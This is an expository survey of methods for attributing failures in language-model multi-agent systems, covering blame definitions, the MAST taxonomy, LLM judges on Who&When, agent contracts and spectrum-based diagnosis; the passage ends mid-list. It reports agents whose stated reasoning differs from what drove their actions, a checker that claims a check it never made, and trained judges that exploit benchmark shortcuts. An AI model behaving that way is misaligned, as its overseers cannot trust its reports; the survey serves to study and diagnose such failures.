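Causation also ignores what an agent could have known. The writer in the original report is a cause too if leaving out the figure would have prevented the failure, even though it had no reason to doubt the figure. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as its average responsibility over all the situations it should have considered possible before it acted. Suppose the checker knows that one in ten of the researcher's figures is wrong. If it approves a figure without looking at the source, it would be fully responsible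 in one situation out of ten and not responsible in the others, so its blame is 0.1. To apply this to a language model, an investigator needs to know what information was in its input, which is another reason to record inputs.

These definitions are precise, but they assume that the system's equations are known. Nobody can write equations for how a language model will respond to a corrected message, so an investigator would have to estimate the effect of each correction, and of pairs and larger groups of corrections, from repeated runs. This is possible for a short run with few corrections to test. For a log of 130 steps, the degree of responsibility is mainly useful as a reminder to test corrections together when no single one works.

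Failures with no single decisive error may be common. When Chen and colleagues tested suspected errors by changing a step and rerunning the system, they observed only the next three steps instead of waiting for the final result. One of their reasons was that many failures came from problems in the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not lead to success. No single error is decisive in such failures, but they don't report how many there were.

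It is reasonable to blame one agent for a failure when it didn't follow clear instructions that it could have followed, when correcting that mistake would have been enough to prevent the failure, and when no other agent was responsible for catching it. In the version with the publisher, the researcher meets all these conditions if its instructions were clear and the right figure was available.

### How many failures lie in the design?

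MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types by Cemri and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to count the different kinds of failure. They ran seven multi-agent systems, mostly for programming or general office and web tasks, and collected more than 200 traces averaging over 15,000 lines. Experts read more than 150 traces from five of the systems, noted what went wrong without a fixed list of categories, and then grouped their notes into types.

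When three experts first used the types to label the same five traces, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote the definitions, tried them on new traces and eventually reached 0.88. However, the agreement study covered just 15 traces, and the annotators had spent about ten hours resolving their differences. OpenAI's o1 model also labelled traces automatically, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

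The shares below come from the version of April 2025 and from a later conference version with 1,642 traces.

| Category | Examples of failure types | April 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps; disobeying the task specification; not knowing when to stop | 42% | about 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning; not asking for clarification | 37% | about 32% |
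| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking badly or not at all | 21% | about 24% |

The combined share of almost 80% for design and communication appears to be a share of labels, not of failed runs, because a run can have several labels and the shares add up to 100%. One run in which an agent repeats itself, ignores another agent and stops too early would count towards all three categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which presents a different taxonomy, also allows several labels per run because failures can have several interacting causes.

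The category names are also misleading about causes. "System design" includes agents that disobey the task specification (11% of labels in the April version) and agents that repeat steps (17%), but either failure may be due to the instructions or to a weak model. "Misalignment between agents" includes actions that don't match the agent's own reasoning (14%), which can happen to an agent working alone. Without these three types, the share for design and communication falls from 79% to about 37%. On the other hand, some verification failures are design faults, because the developer never gave any agent the job of checking, and counting these would raise the share.

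Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran into the same difficulty when they applied MAST to three of their forecasting failures. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Under MAST, this is inadequate checking, but because all five arrangements used the same language model and tools, the fault could equally lie in how the agents were arranged. In another failure, a consensus rule drew the agents towards a middling forecast, and none of the MAST types fitted it well.

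Changing the design while keeping the model is a more direct test. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a simulated software company that solved only a third of its programming tasks in their main tests. Clearer roles improved its success rate by 9.4%, and a new arrangement of the agents by 15.6%. Design was evidently part of the problem, but many tasks still failed after both changes. The remaining failures could come from the model or from undiscovered design faults.

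The models are also old now, since Cemri and colleagues list GPT-4o and Claude 3, both from 2024, for their main comparison of failure rates. They conjecture that better models will not be enough, because organisations of capable people also fail when their structure is bad. This is convincing for failures caused by conflicting instructions, which a more obedient model would still follow. It is less convincing for repeated steps or forgotten context, which newer models may well avoid. The frequencies describe teams of 2024 models on these particular tasks, so they shouldn't guide a developer deciding where to look first in a current system.

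### Writing down what each agent must do

Both rules for assigning blame depend on what the agents should have done. Identifying a decisive error requires a "correct" action to compare it with, and the role-based version of inevitable failure requires a list of who had to check what. *Position: Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, argues that researchers should write down what agents are supposed to do before developing explanation methods.

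The paper proposes two documents. A *research contract* states what the explanation is about, who it is for, which unit an investigator can change, how to measure success, what adversaries to expect and what an auditor must be able to check. An *agent contract* lists an agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions, along with criteria for violations and chains of accountability. For the sales report, part of the agent contracts might look like this:

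| | Researcher | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Give a source for every figure | Compare every figure with its source |
| May | Use provisional figures if it labels them | Send the report back |
| Must not | Estimate a missing figure | Approve a figure that it cannot check |

The best argument for such contracts is that explaining a deviation requires a baseline. If the researcher made up its figure and the checker never opened the source, both violated their contracts, and the developer has two specific things to repair. If the checker had no access to the source, its contract required it to send the report back. A contract can also reveal faults in runs that succeed, as Han's rule about copied reports did in the BETA run. Anyone who compared the writer's contract with the checker's before the first run would see the conflict between the single figure and the range.

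The position paper reviews 2,381 papers on multi-agent systems from leading machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025 to show that current practice falls short. It finds that 65% do not specify who the work is for, 76% give no quantitative bounds for evaluation and 99% do not address auditability. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the review covers papers related to multi-agent systems in general, and a paper on a faster training algorithm has little reason to discuss auditors. Figures for only the papers that propose explanations would be more informative.

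A more serious objection is that nobody can list everything an open-ended agent should do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which studies agreements that software can enforce, gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agents could fulfil every clause and still book a useless trip, and an investigator who relied on the contract would find no one to blame. The paper suggests having other agents draft the clauses and search for unwanted results that would satisfy them, so that people can correct the contract before signing it. This should catch mismatched dates, but it is less likely to catch problems that arise only when the agents use an unfamiliar website or tool.

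Contracts can also change during a run. *Let's Talk This Out* (2026) builds on *assume–guarantee contracts*, in which a component guarantees a result as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. The writer could guarantee an accurate report on the assumption that the figures it receives are right. When an assumption fails, the components negotiate a new contract, starting from the violation. This reduces the need to foresee everything but makes the later investigation harder. If the checker agreed at step 3 to accept figures without sources, approving one at step 4 was not a violation, so the trace needs to record which contract applied at each step.

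Some obligations are much easier to write in advance than others. A developer could not have listed every page the Chicago team might fail to read, or what to do in each case, but could have required every stated frequency to rest on recorded observations. That rule would have been enough to mark the answer of 30% as a violation, though not to show whether the tool, the agent that used it or the workflow needed repair.

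## Can a language model find the faulty agent by reading the log?

Three experts labelled the Who&When failures by hand, which was slow, and several research groups have since tried using a language model, which they call a *judge*, to do this. The judge reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. In tests published in October 2026, the best judges agreed with the experts about the step in roughly half of the short logs and a third of the long ones.

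### The 2025 experiments

The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, the hand-designed Magentic-One, produced 58 of the failures, and its logs have up to 130 steps. The experts divided the failures among themselves, discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work.

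Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of reading a log, mainly with GPT-4o:

- *All at once*: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads the log in order and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, reads only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

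The scores below are averaged over tests in which the judge had the correct answer to the team's question and tests in which it didn't.

| | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

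Averaged over both kinds of log, the judges named the faulty agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once (53.5%) and the faulty step most accurately when they read step by step (14.2%). Random guessing would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the judges were much better than chance at naming agents but barely better at naming steps. On the short logs, judges that read everything at once named the step less accurately than random guessing would.

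Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat when identifying the faulty agent. Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a judge that always blamed it would beat random guessing without reading the log.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much of the log the judge reads at once. To identify the faulty agent, the judge has to compare what all the agents did, and a judge that reads step by step may stop too soon. In the sales report from the previous section, it might blame the planner for a vague request before reaching the researcher's wrong figure. Identifying the faulty step requires finding one detail in a long text, which the models of the time did badly. Reading in order makes this easier because the judge only has to decide about one step at a time.

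The near misses fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labeled step in the Magentic-One logs, the judge that read the whole log at once scored 43% and the judge that read it step by step scored 34%. The first judge often found the right part of the run but not the exact step. Some of these near misses are luck, because the accepted range covers about a fifth of a 50-step log.

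Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and it fell faster for identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had step accuracy close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also had the judge choose an agent from the whole log and then go through that agent's steps in order. This combination raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs to 12%, but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

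Step-by-step reading had no such advantage in the TraceElephant tests by Chen and colleagues. GPT-4o named the right step in 28% of failures when it read everything at once and in 17% when it read step by step. They suspect that the growing log became too long for the model in the later rounds. A developer shouldn't assume that either method is generally better for finding the faulty step.

### Newer models and better prompts

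GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models Who&When logs with a plain prompt.

| | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 57% | 51% | 25% |
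| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 68% | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 79% | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 82% | 51% | 36% |

The improvement is large, since GPT-4o with the three original methods never identified more than 26% of the faulty steps in the short logs or 9% in the long Magentic-One logs, even when it was given the correct answer to the task. But the percentages come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, which are too few to rank the models. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 identified 11 faulty steps and Opus 5 identified 10. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests judges on 126 cases of its own, likewise reports that its top scorer is one of eight judges whose scores are too close to rank.

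Zheng and colleagues report that the seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, named the right step in at most 11% of the long logs, while the closed models did so in 25% to 39%. These figures seem to conflict with their claims that accuracy does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability, and that the closed models were only modestly better than small open ones on the long logs.

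Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) got similar results in *BLADE* on the full set of 184 logs. They used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and did not give it the correct answers to the teams' questions. Given each log all at once, Jev picked the right step in 50% of the short logs and 24% of the Magentic-One logs. GPT-4o had scored 14% and 4% under the same conditions.

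Their own method raised Jev's scores to 54% and 31%. It identifies which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information properly. In one failed run, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Checking how that agent used the result shows that the error began with the agent, not the program. The extra checks help, but most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. On the Magentic-One logs, plain binary search with Jev also reached 31%.

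Prompts can make a bigger difference to an older model. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o go through each log twice. On the first pass it listed a few suspicious steps, and on the second it read the whole log with those steps flagged. The first pass worked best when GPT-4o looked for repeated commands and for agents that acted outside their role. Without being given the correct answers, GPT-4o then named the right step in 33% of the short logs and 28% of the Magentic-One logs.

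When Sun and colleagues flagged random steps instead of suspicious ones, GPT-4o still scored 32% on the short logs and 15% on the long ones, so much of this gain did not depend on choosing the steps well. Choosing them well helped GPT-4o get two more of the 126 failures right on the short logs and seven more of the 54 on the long ones. The rest of the gain may come from the wording of the second prompt or from differences between the tests, since Sun and colleagues apparently took GPT-4o's earlier scores from the 2025 paper instead of measuring them again.

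A judge is usually more accurate when it is given the correct answer. If it has the correct sales figure, for example, it can look for the step where the wrong number first appears. In TraceElephant, providing the answer raised the accuracy of the best judge using only the trace from 59% to 66% for identifying the faulty agent and from 26% to 30% for identifying the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, but in two of their twelve comparisons the judge identified slightly fewer steps correctly with it. Developers can provide the answer when they test a team of agents on questions with known answers. After a failure in real use, the correct answer may not be known yet, so the scores without it are a better guide to how accurate a judge would be in that situation.

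### Seeing what the agents saw

Logs like those in Who&When leave out the agents' inputs. If the agent writing the sales report uses a wrong figure, such a log may not show whether that agent ever received a message with the right one. The TraceElephant traces include the inputs, along with descriptions of the system and its agents. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answers and tools for looking up individual steps, and removed parts of the record to measure how much its accuracy fell.

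| What the judge could see | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the descriptions of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 22% and 76% between the top and bottom rows. These are relative gains. In absolute terms, the full record added 12 or 13 percentage points, which is still a lot for a change that doesn't require a better model. The inputs matter most for finding the faulty step, probably because they show whether an agent received bad information or mishandled good information.

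The inputs are fairly easy to collect. Chen and colleagues recorded every request and reply with a small program placed between the agents and the language model, so they didn't have to rewrite the agents. A developer can do the same with an existing team of agents, as long as the program is in place before the failure happens.

Even with full traces, the judge had trouble with mistakes that took a while to show. For example, a bad plan by the orchestrator can look reasonable until a later agent tries to carry it out. In Magentic-One runs, the judge found the responsible step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. This is a serious weakness because that system's responsible steps cluster near the beginning.

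Chen and colleagues also let the judge test up to three suspected steps by changing what the agent was told and rerunning the next few steps. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, which means the judge found the faulty step in about seven more of the 220 failures.

### Judges trained on artificial failures

Training a judge takes more labelled failures than experts can easily supply, so researchers create failures whose cause they know. The largest collection is Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built it by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping only the runs that then failed. Its labels are therefore based on an experiment, unlike those in Who&When, which are based on expert judgement. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have several acceptable answers.

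The best-known trained judge is AgenTracer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as a version of the open model Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 labelled failures. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), AgenTracer's makers built the training set by inserting faults and by replaying runs with changes. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other methods, but couldn't match the published performance and left all four out of their comparison.

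Other researchers train without labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) trains a judge on failed runs that aren't labelled with where they went wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains on 103 runs, all successful, and tests on failed ones.

Inserted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues' method named the right step in 81% of the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, compared with 31% of that system's natural failures. Run length explains part of this difference, but the method was still right in 56% of the inserted-error runs with more than seven agent steps.

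Inserting an error into a run can leave traces in the log that reveal where the error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which a single agent plays a text game. In all but one of them, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error in 99.7% of these runs, regardless of what the reasoning says.

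Xu and Gao trained two open models on these runs, and both scored at least 99.7%, while an untrained GPT-4.1 scored 59%. They then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without moving the error. The smaller trained model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. The trained models had learned to look for where the reasoning stops, so their original scores overstated how well they could debug.

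Guo and colleagues found a similar leak in the Magentic-One part of the collection. The orchestrator keeps a record of its instructions, and in 636 of 811 runs the only step that didn't match this record was the one with the inserted error. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing their judges. Researchers who use the collection without removing it may report inflated scores.

Xu and Gao also compared judges on AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both inserted and natural failures. The task is to raise an alarm at the faulty step while the run is still in progress.

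| | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that sees only the words of the current step | 66% | 20% |
| Trained probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, untrained | 64% | 55% |

The two trained methods did much worse on natural failures, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on them. The type of task may explain some of this, because every programming failure in the set is an inserted error and most of the natural failures come from other tasks. When Xu and Gao looked only at tasks that involve acting as an agent, the gaps shrank and could have been due to chance. A developer who wants to use a trained judge should therefore first test it on natural failures from their own system.

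Scores that give partial credit can also mislead. In Aegis, a benchmark with 9,533 failed runs according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the task is to name every faulty agent. On 600 of these runs, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 scored 50% with partial credit, compared with 49% for blaming every agent in every run. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 21% of the runs, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. Only the exact score reflects the time a developer would waste on agents that work properly.

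### Adding up many verdicts

A judge that is often wrong about single failures can still show which agent needs attention, if its mistakes are spread fairly evenly across the agents. Suppose a team fails 100 times, and the researcher is responsible for 60 of the failures, the checker for 24 and the writer for 16. One judge is right half the time, whichever agent is responsible, and divides its mistakes equally between the other two. A second judge, biased against the writer, correctly identifies all the writer's failures but also attributes half of each other agent's failures to the writer.

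| | Researcher | Checker | Writer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number of failures | 60 | 24 | 16 | – |
| Blamed by the judge with even mistakes | 40 | 31 | 29 | 50 |
| Blamed by the biased judge | 30 | 12 | 58 | 58 |

The judge whose mistakes are spread evenly understates the differences between the agents but ranks them correctly, and the ranking becomes more reliable as more failures are collected. The biased judge gives more correct verdicts but would send the developer to the agent with the fewest faults. Collecting more failures would only make this wrong result look more certain. A vote among several judges doesn't help if they share the same bias.

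Zhang and colleagues found some support for adding up verdicts across many failures. In the Magentic-One failures, the web-browsing agent got the most blame under all three ways of reading the log, and also from the experts. This test is weak because it covers only one system, and because a judge that always blamed the web-browsing agent would also have passed.

There are also signs that judges tend to blame steps that come after the real error. When Xu and Gao changed where the reasoning stops, the trained models did this in every new mistake they made, mostly choosing steps near the end of the run. GPT-4o's difficulty with early mistakes in Magentic-One could have a similar effect. A chart of the steps it blames would probably make failures seem to start later than they do, so the developer might overlook the planning.

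Checking a random sample of verdicts by hand is a good way to detect such a bias. In the example, a developer who examined 20 of the 58 verdicts against the writer would find that about 14 were wrong and that the researcher had caused most of those failures.

Another option is to have the model judge successful runs as well as failed ones. *From Features to Actions* had a language model check complete runs for several kinds of problem without telling it which had succeeded. Agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. If a judge reports a problem too often in all runs, comparing the two groups cancels out some of the excess. The comparison does not show that the problem caused the failures, because a hard task could make an agent both lose track of the state and fail.

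### Are the agents' stated reasons the real causes?

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so a log can seem to contain its own explanation. Models that judge these logs depend heavily on this reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 59% to 15%, and the accuracy of two other models fell by about as much.

*From Features to Actions* warns that an agent's written account of its reasoning can differ from what drove its behaviour. We know what caused the errors in the text-game runs because the benchmark's makers induced them by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In one run, the agent said that a book was ready to be put in its place, although it hadn't found the book. A developer who didn't know about the added instruction would conclude that the agent had lost track of the book, and might try to improve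 its memory.

The false statement may still have helped cause the next action, since the instruction could have led the agent to write that the book was ready, and that sentence could have led to the action. The stated reason would then be an intermediate cause, and fixing it would leave the original fault in place.

In some MAST failures, agents acted against their own written reasoning, so that reasoning clearly didn't determine the action. Annotators can notice such a mismatch only when it is visible in the trace. When the reasoning fits the action, the agent may have acted for that reason, or it may have produced a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway. These findings show that an agent's stated reasons can be wrong or incomplete explanations of why it acted, but they don't show how often this happens in failed runs.

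A developer can test a stated reason by removing or changing it just before the action, then comparing several of these reruns with unchanged ones. If the agent still acts the same way, it didn't need that reason. If its behaviour changes, the written text influenced the action, although something earlier may have caused the agent to write it. When reruns are too expensive, *From Features to Actions* recommends comparing each stated intention with the action and tool result that followed. This would catch a checker that reports comparing a figure with its source but never opened the source.

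### Can the judge's explanation be trusted?

A judge usually gives reasons for its verdict, and these can be unfaithful even if the agents' reasons are not. In an extreme case, the models that Xu and Gao trained named the right step almost every time because of where the reasoning stopped. If one had explained its choice by describing the agent's mistake, the description might have been accurate, but the model would not have chosen the step for that reason.

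*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has GPT-5.1 score judges' explanations from 1 to 10, based partly on how well they match the reasons human annotators gave. A high score suggests that a person would find the explanation convincing, but it doesn't show that the judge reached its verdict for the reasons it gave, or that the explanation identifies the cause of the failure.

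Changing the log and asking for a new verdict is a more direct test of what a model relies on. Xu and Gao reworded the faulty step while keeping its claims the same, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. The models were therefore probably not reacting to particular phrases. Testing whether they relied on the mistaken claim itself would require correcting the claim and checking whether they still blamed that step.

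Zheng and colleagues suggest that a language model's activations may contain information about the faulty step that its answers leave out. With ordinary prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, but a probe trained on its activations found the step in 48%. They then used internal signals to steer the model's answer towards the step it attended to most, which raised its accuracy to 30%.

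It is less clear that the model has identified which step caused the failure. Zheng and colleagues trained the probe on labelled failures, so the probe could have learned what steps labelled as the cause usually look like in this dataset. The probe in the AFTraj test scored 78% on inserted errors and 31% on natural failures, which shows that such a probe can do much worse on a different kind of failure.

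A developer repairing a team needs the judge's explanation to be correct about the run more than faithful to the judge's own reasoning. The developer can often check directly whether it is correct. For example, if the explanation is that the researcher agent misread a web page, the developer can compare the page with the figure in the log.

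## Can faults be located by comparing runs and tracing dependencies?

A judge that reads one log may see several things that look wrong, most of which may be harmless. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Magentic-One had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. Magentic-One searched the web with an inaccurate description at step 3 and made much the same mistake at step 21. The judge blamed a file-reading step between the two, apparently because that step's output contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

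Engineers had other ways of finding faults long before language-model agents existed. They can compare a run with a description of correct behaviour or with other runs, or trace the visible error back through the steps that led to it.

### Comparing a run with a model of correct behaviour

In *model-based diagnosis*, someone first writes a formal model of how the system should behave. If the system's actual output contradicts the model, a program uses the model to work out which faulty components would explain the difference. *Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022) surveys twenty years of research applying this idea to teams of agents.

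The program begins by assuming that every agent is healthy. *Local Diagnosis*, which follows Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory, defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of agents that we must stop assuming are healthy to make the model and the observations consistent. A *conflict* is a set of agents that cannot all be healthy, given the model and the observations, so every diagnosis must include at least one agent from each conflict.

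Suppose agent A looks up a company's European sales in euros, agent C looks up its Japanese sales in yen, and agent B converts both figures into dollars. Both dollar figures contradict the company's accounts. The European figure depends on A and B, so {A, B} is a conflict. The Japanese figure depends on B and C, so {B, C} is another.

| Faulty agents | Explains the European figure | Explains the Japanese figure | Minimal diagnosis |
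|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No, because B is enough |

Either B is faulty, or A and C both are. If each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a fault in B alone is 19 times as likely as faults in A and C alone. The difference would be smaller if A and C ran on the same language model and both tended to misread tables. The developer can also check A's figure in euros. If it is right, A worked correctly, so B must be faulty.

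Kalech and Natan distinguish faults in the agents' plans from faults in their coordination. Kalech and Kaminka point out in *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* that coordination failures often lie at the boundaries between agents, so coordination needs its own model. When the two cautious robots from the first section meet at a doorway, each does what a model of its own policy predicts, so there is no contradiction. Adding a rule that one of them must go first would produce a conflict containing both robots.

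Writing such models takes a lot of work. Passos, Abreu and Rossetti (2015) argue in *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems* that it is also error-prone, and that anything the designers leave out can prevent the program from recognising a fault. Some models also make assumptions that language-model teams don't satisfy. For example, Natan, Stern and colleagues diagnose failed team plans in a formalism where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

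Nobody can predict the exact output of a healthy language-model agent, but a developer can write rules it must obey, such as the agent contracts discussed earlier, and use those rules as a partial model of how it should behave.

### Counting actions in failed and successful runs

*Spectrum analysis* needs no model of correct behaviour. It comes from software testing, where a program records which parts of the code each test runs and ranks them by how closely their use goes together with failure. For a team of agents, the developer can repeat the same task many times and count how often each action occurs in failed and successful runs. The Ochiai score, one of the standard formulas, is

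score = f / √(F × (f + s))

Here *F* is the number of failed runs, *f* is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and *s* is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose a team fails ten times and succeeds ten times:

| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a vague description | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Draw up a plan | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
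| Misread a table | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Check the figure against its source | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |

The vague search scores 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.80 and correctly ranks first. Planning scores 10 / √(10 × 20) = 0.71, even though it happens in every run and so can't explain why only some fail. The scores are therefore useful only for ranking, and the ranking can be wrong too. Misreading the table may ruin every run in which it happens, but it ranks below planning because most of the failures have another cause.

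The check ranks last, even though runs tend to fail without it, because the formula counts only the presence of an action. A developer could fix this by counting "no check" as a separate event, which would occur in 8 failed and 2 successful runs and score 0.80.

Passos and colleagues applied spectrum analysis to teams of software agents ten years before Ge and colleagues. They noticed that agents, unlike lines of code, are nearly always active, so a record of which agents took part is useless. They instead recorded whether each agent performed worse than expected at each time step, and discarded the steps in which all the agents did well or all did badly. In their small example, agent 5 misjudges its distance from gold nuggets the team has to collect. It underperformed in three of the four remaining steps where the team was failing and in none where the team was doing well. Its score on another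 formula was 0.75, and the next highest was 0.40.

In the full experiment, with 25 agents and faults planted in the code, the best 10 of 42 formulas reached an accuracy of about 96%, measured by how few agents a developer would have to inspect. This is encouraging for trained teams because the method doesn't need readable messages. But the researchers defined "worse than expected" by running a correct version of the same team, so a developer whose team has never worked would have to define it another way.

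### Famas

Famas, the tool that Ge and colleagues built, applies spectrum analysis to language-model teams. Their logs are harder to count because agents word the same action differently each time. Famas works as follows:

1. It runs the failed task again 20 times.
2. A language model reads each log in short pieces and lists what happened as triples of agent, action and resulting state.
3. A language model groups the triples of each agent by meaning, so that two differently worded searches with the same result count as one.
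4. The program scores every triple from the original failed run and reports the one with the highest score.

Its score has four parts:

S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

*K* is the average of the proportion of failed runs that contain the action and, among the runs that contain it, the proportion that failed. Runs in which the action occurs several times count for slightly less. β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurred. β and γ are meant to stop agents that act often from dominating the ranking.

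α is larger if the action occurred repeatedly in the original failed run. With *n* occurrences, it is 1 + log<sub>1/λ</sub> *n*, and Ge and colleagues set λ to 0.9. This gives 1 for a single occurrence, 7.6 for two and 11.4 for three, which is a very steep increase. No action that occurs once can score more than 4, because *K* is at most 1 and each bracket is at most 2. A harmless action that occurs twice in every run would score at least 11 in a set of ten failed and ten successful runs. It would beat an action that occurs once in every failed run and never in a successful one.

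The printed formula therefore often gives more weight to what the team repeated than to what differs between failed and successful runs. Focusing on repetition can be a good rule of thumb, since a stuck team often retries the search that failed. But it can also single out an orchestrator that made a second plan because something else had gone wrong.

Ge and colleagues tested Famas on the 184 Who&When failures and counted an answer as correct only if Famas ranked the labelled step first without a tie.

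| | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famas | 56% | 62% | 24% | 41% |
| Famas with the Ochiai formula | 51% | 62% | 20% | 26% |
| Famas with the Tarantula formula | 0% | 9% | 0% | 7% |

Across all the logs, Famas identified the right agent in 57.6% of failures and the right step in 29.3%. The best GPT-4o judge it was compared with, which was given the correct answers to the tasks, identified the right step in 19.7% of failures. The best of the newer judges that Zheng and colleagues tested did much better than Famas on the short logs and nearly as well as Famas on the Magentic-One logs.

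The Tarantula formula, another standard one, failed almost completely. Ge and colleagues explain that it depends on successful runs, so it gives no meaningful result for a task that fails every time. Famas still gives an answer for such a task, but with no successes to compare against, that answer depends only on how common and how repetitive each action is.

Other results suggest that the comparison contributes less than expected. Famas found 54 of the faulty steps, but 43 without the terms for repetition. With 5 reruns instead of 20, it still found 46 on average. Ge and colleagues tested different values of λ on the same 184 failures, so the chosen value may also suit these logs better than other logs.

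The reruns also used rebuilt versions of the original systems, which Ge and colleagues made from the descriptions in Who&When and ran on the open model Qwen2.5-72B. If a rebuilt team fails for a different reason than the original did, the counts describe the wrong fault. A developer who reruns their own system would avoid this problem.

Diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, averaging 38 minutes for short logs and 248 for Magentic-One logs. This may be acceptable for a recurring failure, but it would be slow for every failure in a busy system. Someone also has to decide whether each rerun succeeded, which is easy when the task has a known answer and much harder for an open-ended report.

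A smaller independent test had less favourable results. For the bachelor's thesis *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen (2026) ran a programming team called HyperAgent 20 times on each of five tasks. Nearly every role takes part in every run, so Nguyen counted each role's messages instead of just whether it took part. On one task, the four most suspicious roles had Ochiai scores between 0.72 and 0.74, too close to distinguish them well. Counting only the messages that resembled the final code worked better, putting the right role first in three of the five tasks. More runs did not reliably improve the results.

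Five tasks are too few for firm conclusions, and a language-model judge supplied the reference answers, so some apparent mistakes may be the judge's. AgentChaosBench, presented in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), would allow a better test. It has 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, covering ten types of injected runtime fault, as well as matching fault-free runs.

### Following the error back through the steps

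If the log shows which steps used the results of which others, a developer can start from the visible error and search only the steps that could have influenced it. *AgentTrace* presents a tool that does this without calling a language model. It represents the run as a *dependency graph*, in which each action is a node and there are three kinds of link:

- from one action to the next by the same agent
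- from the sending of a message to its receipt
- from an action that produces data to an action that uses it

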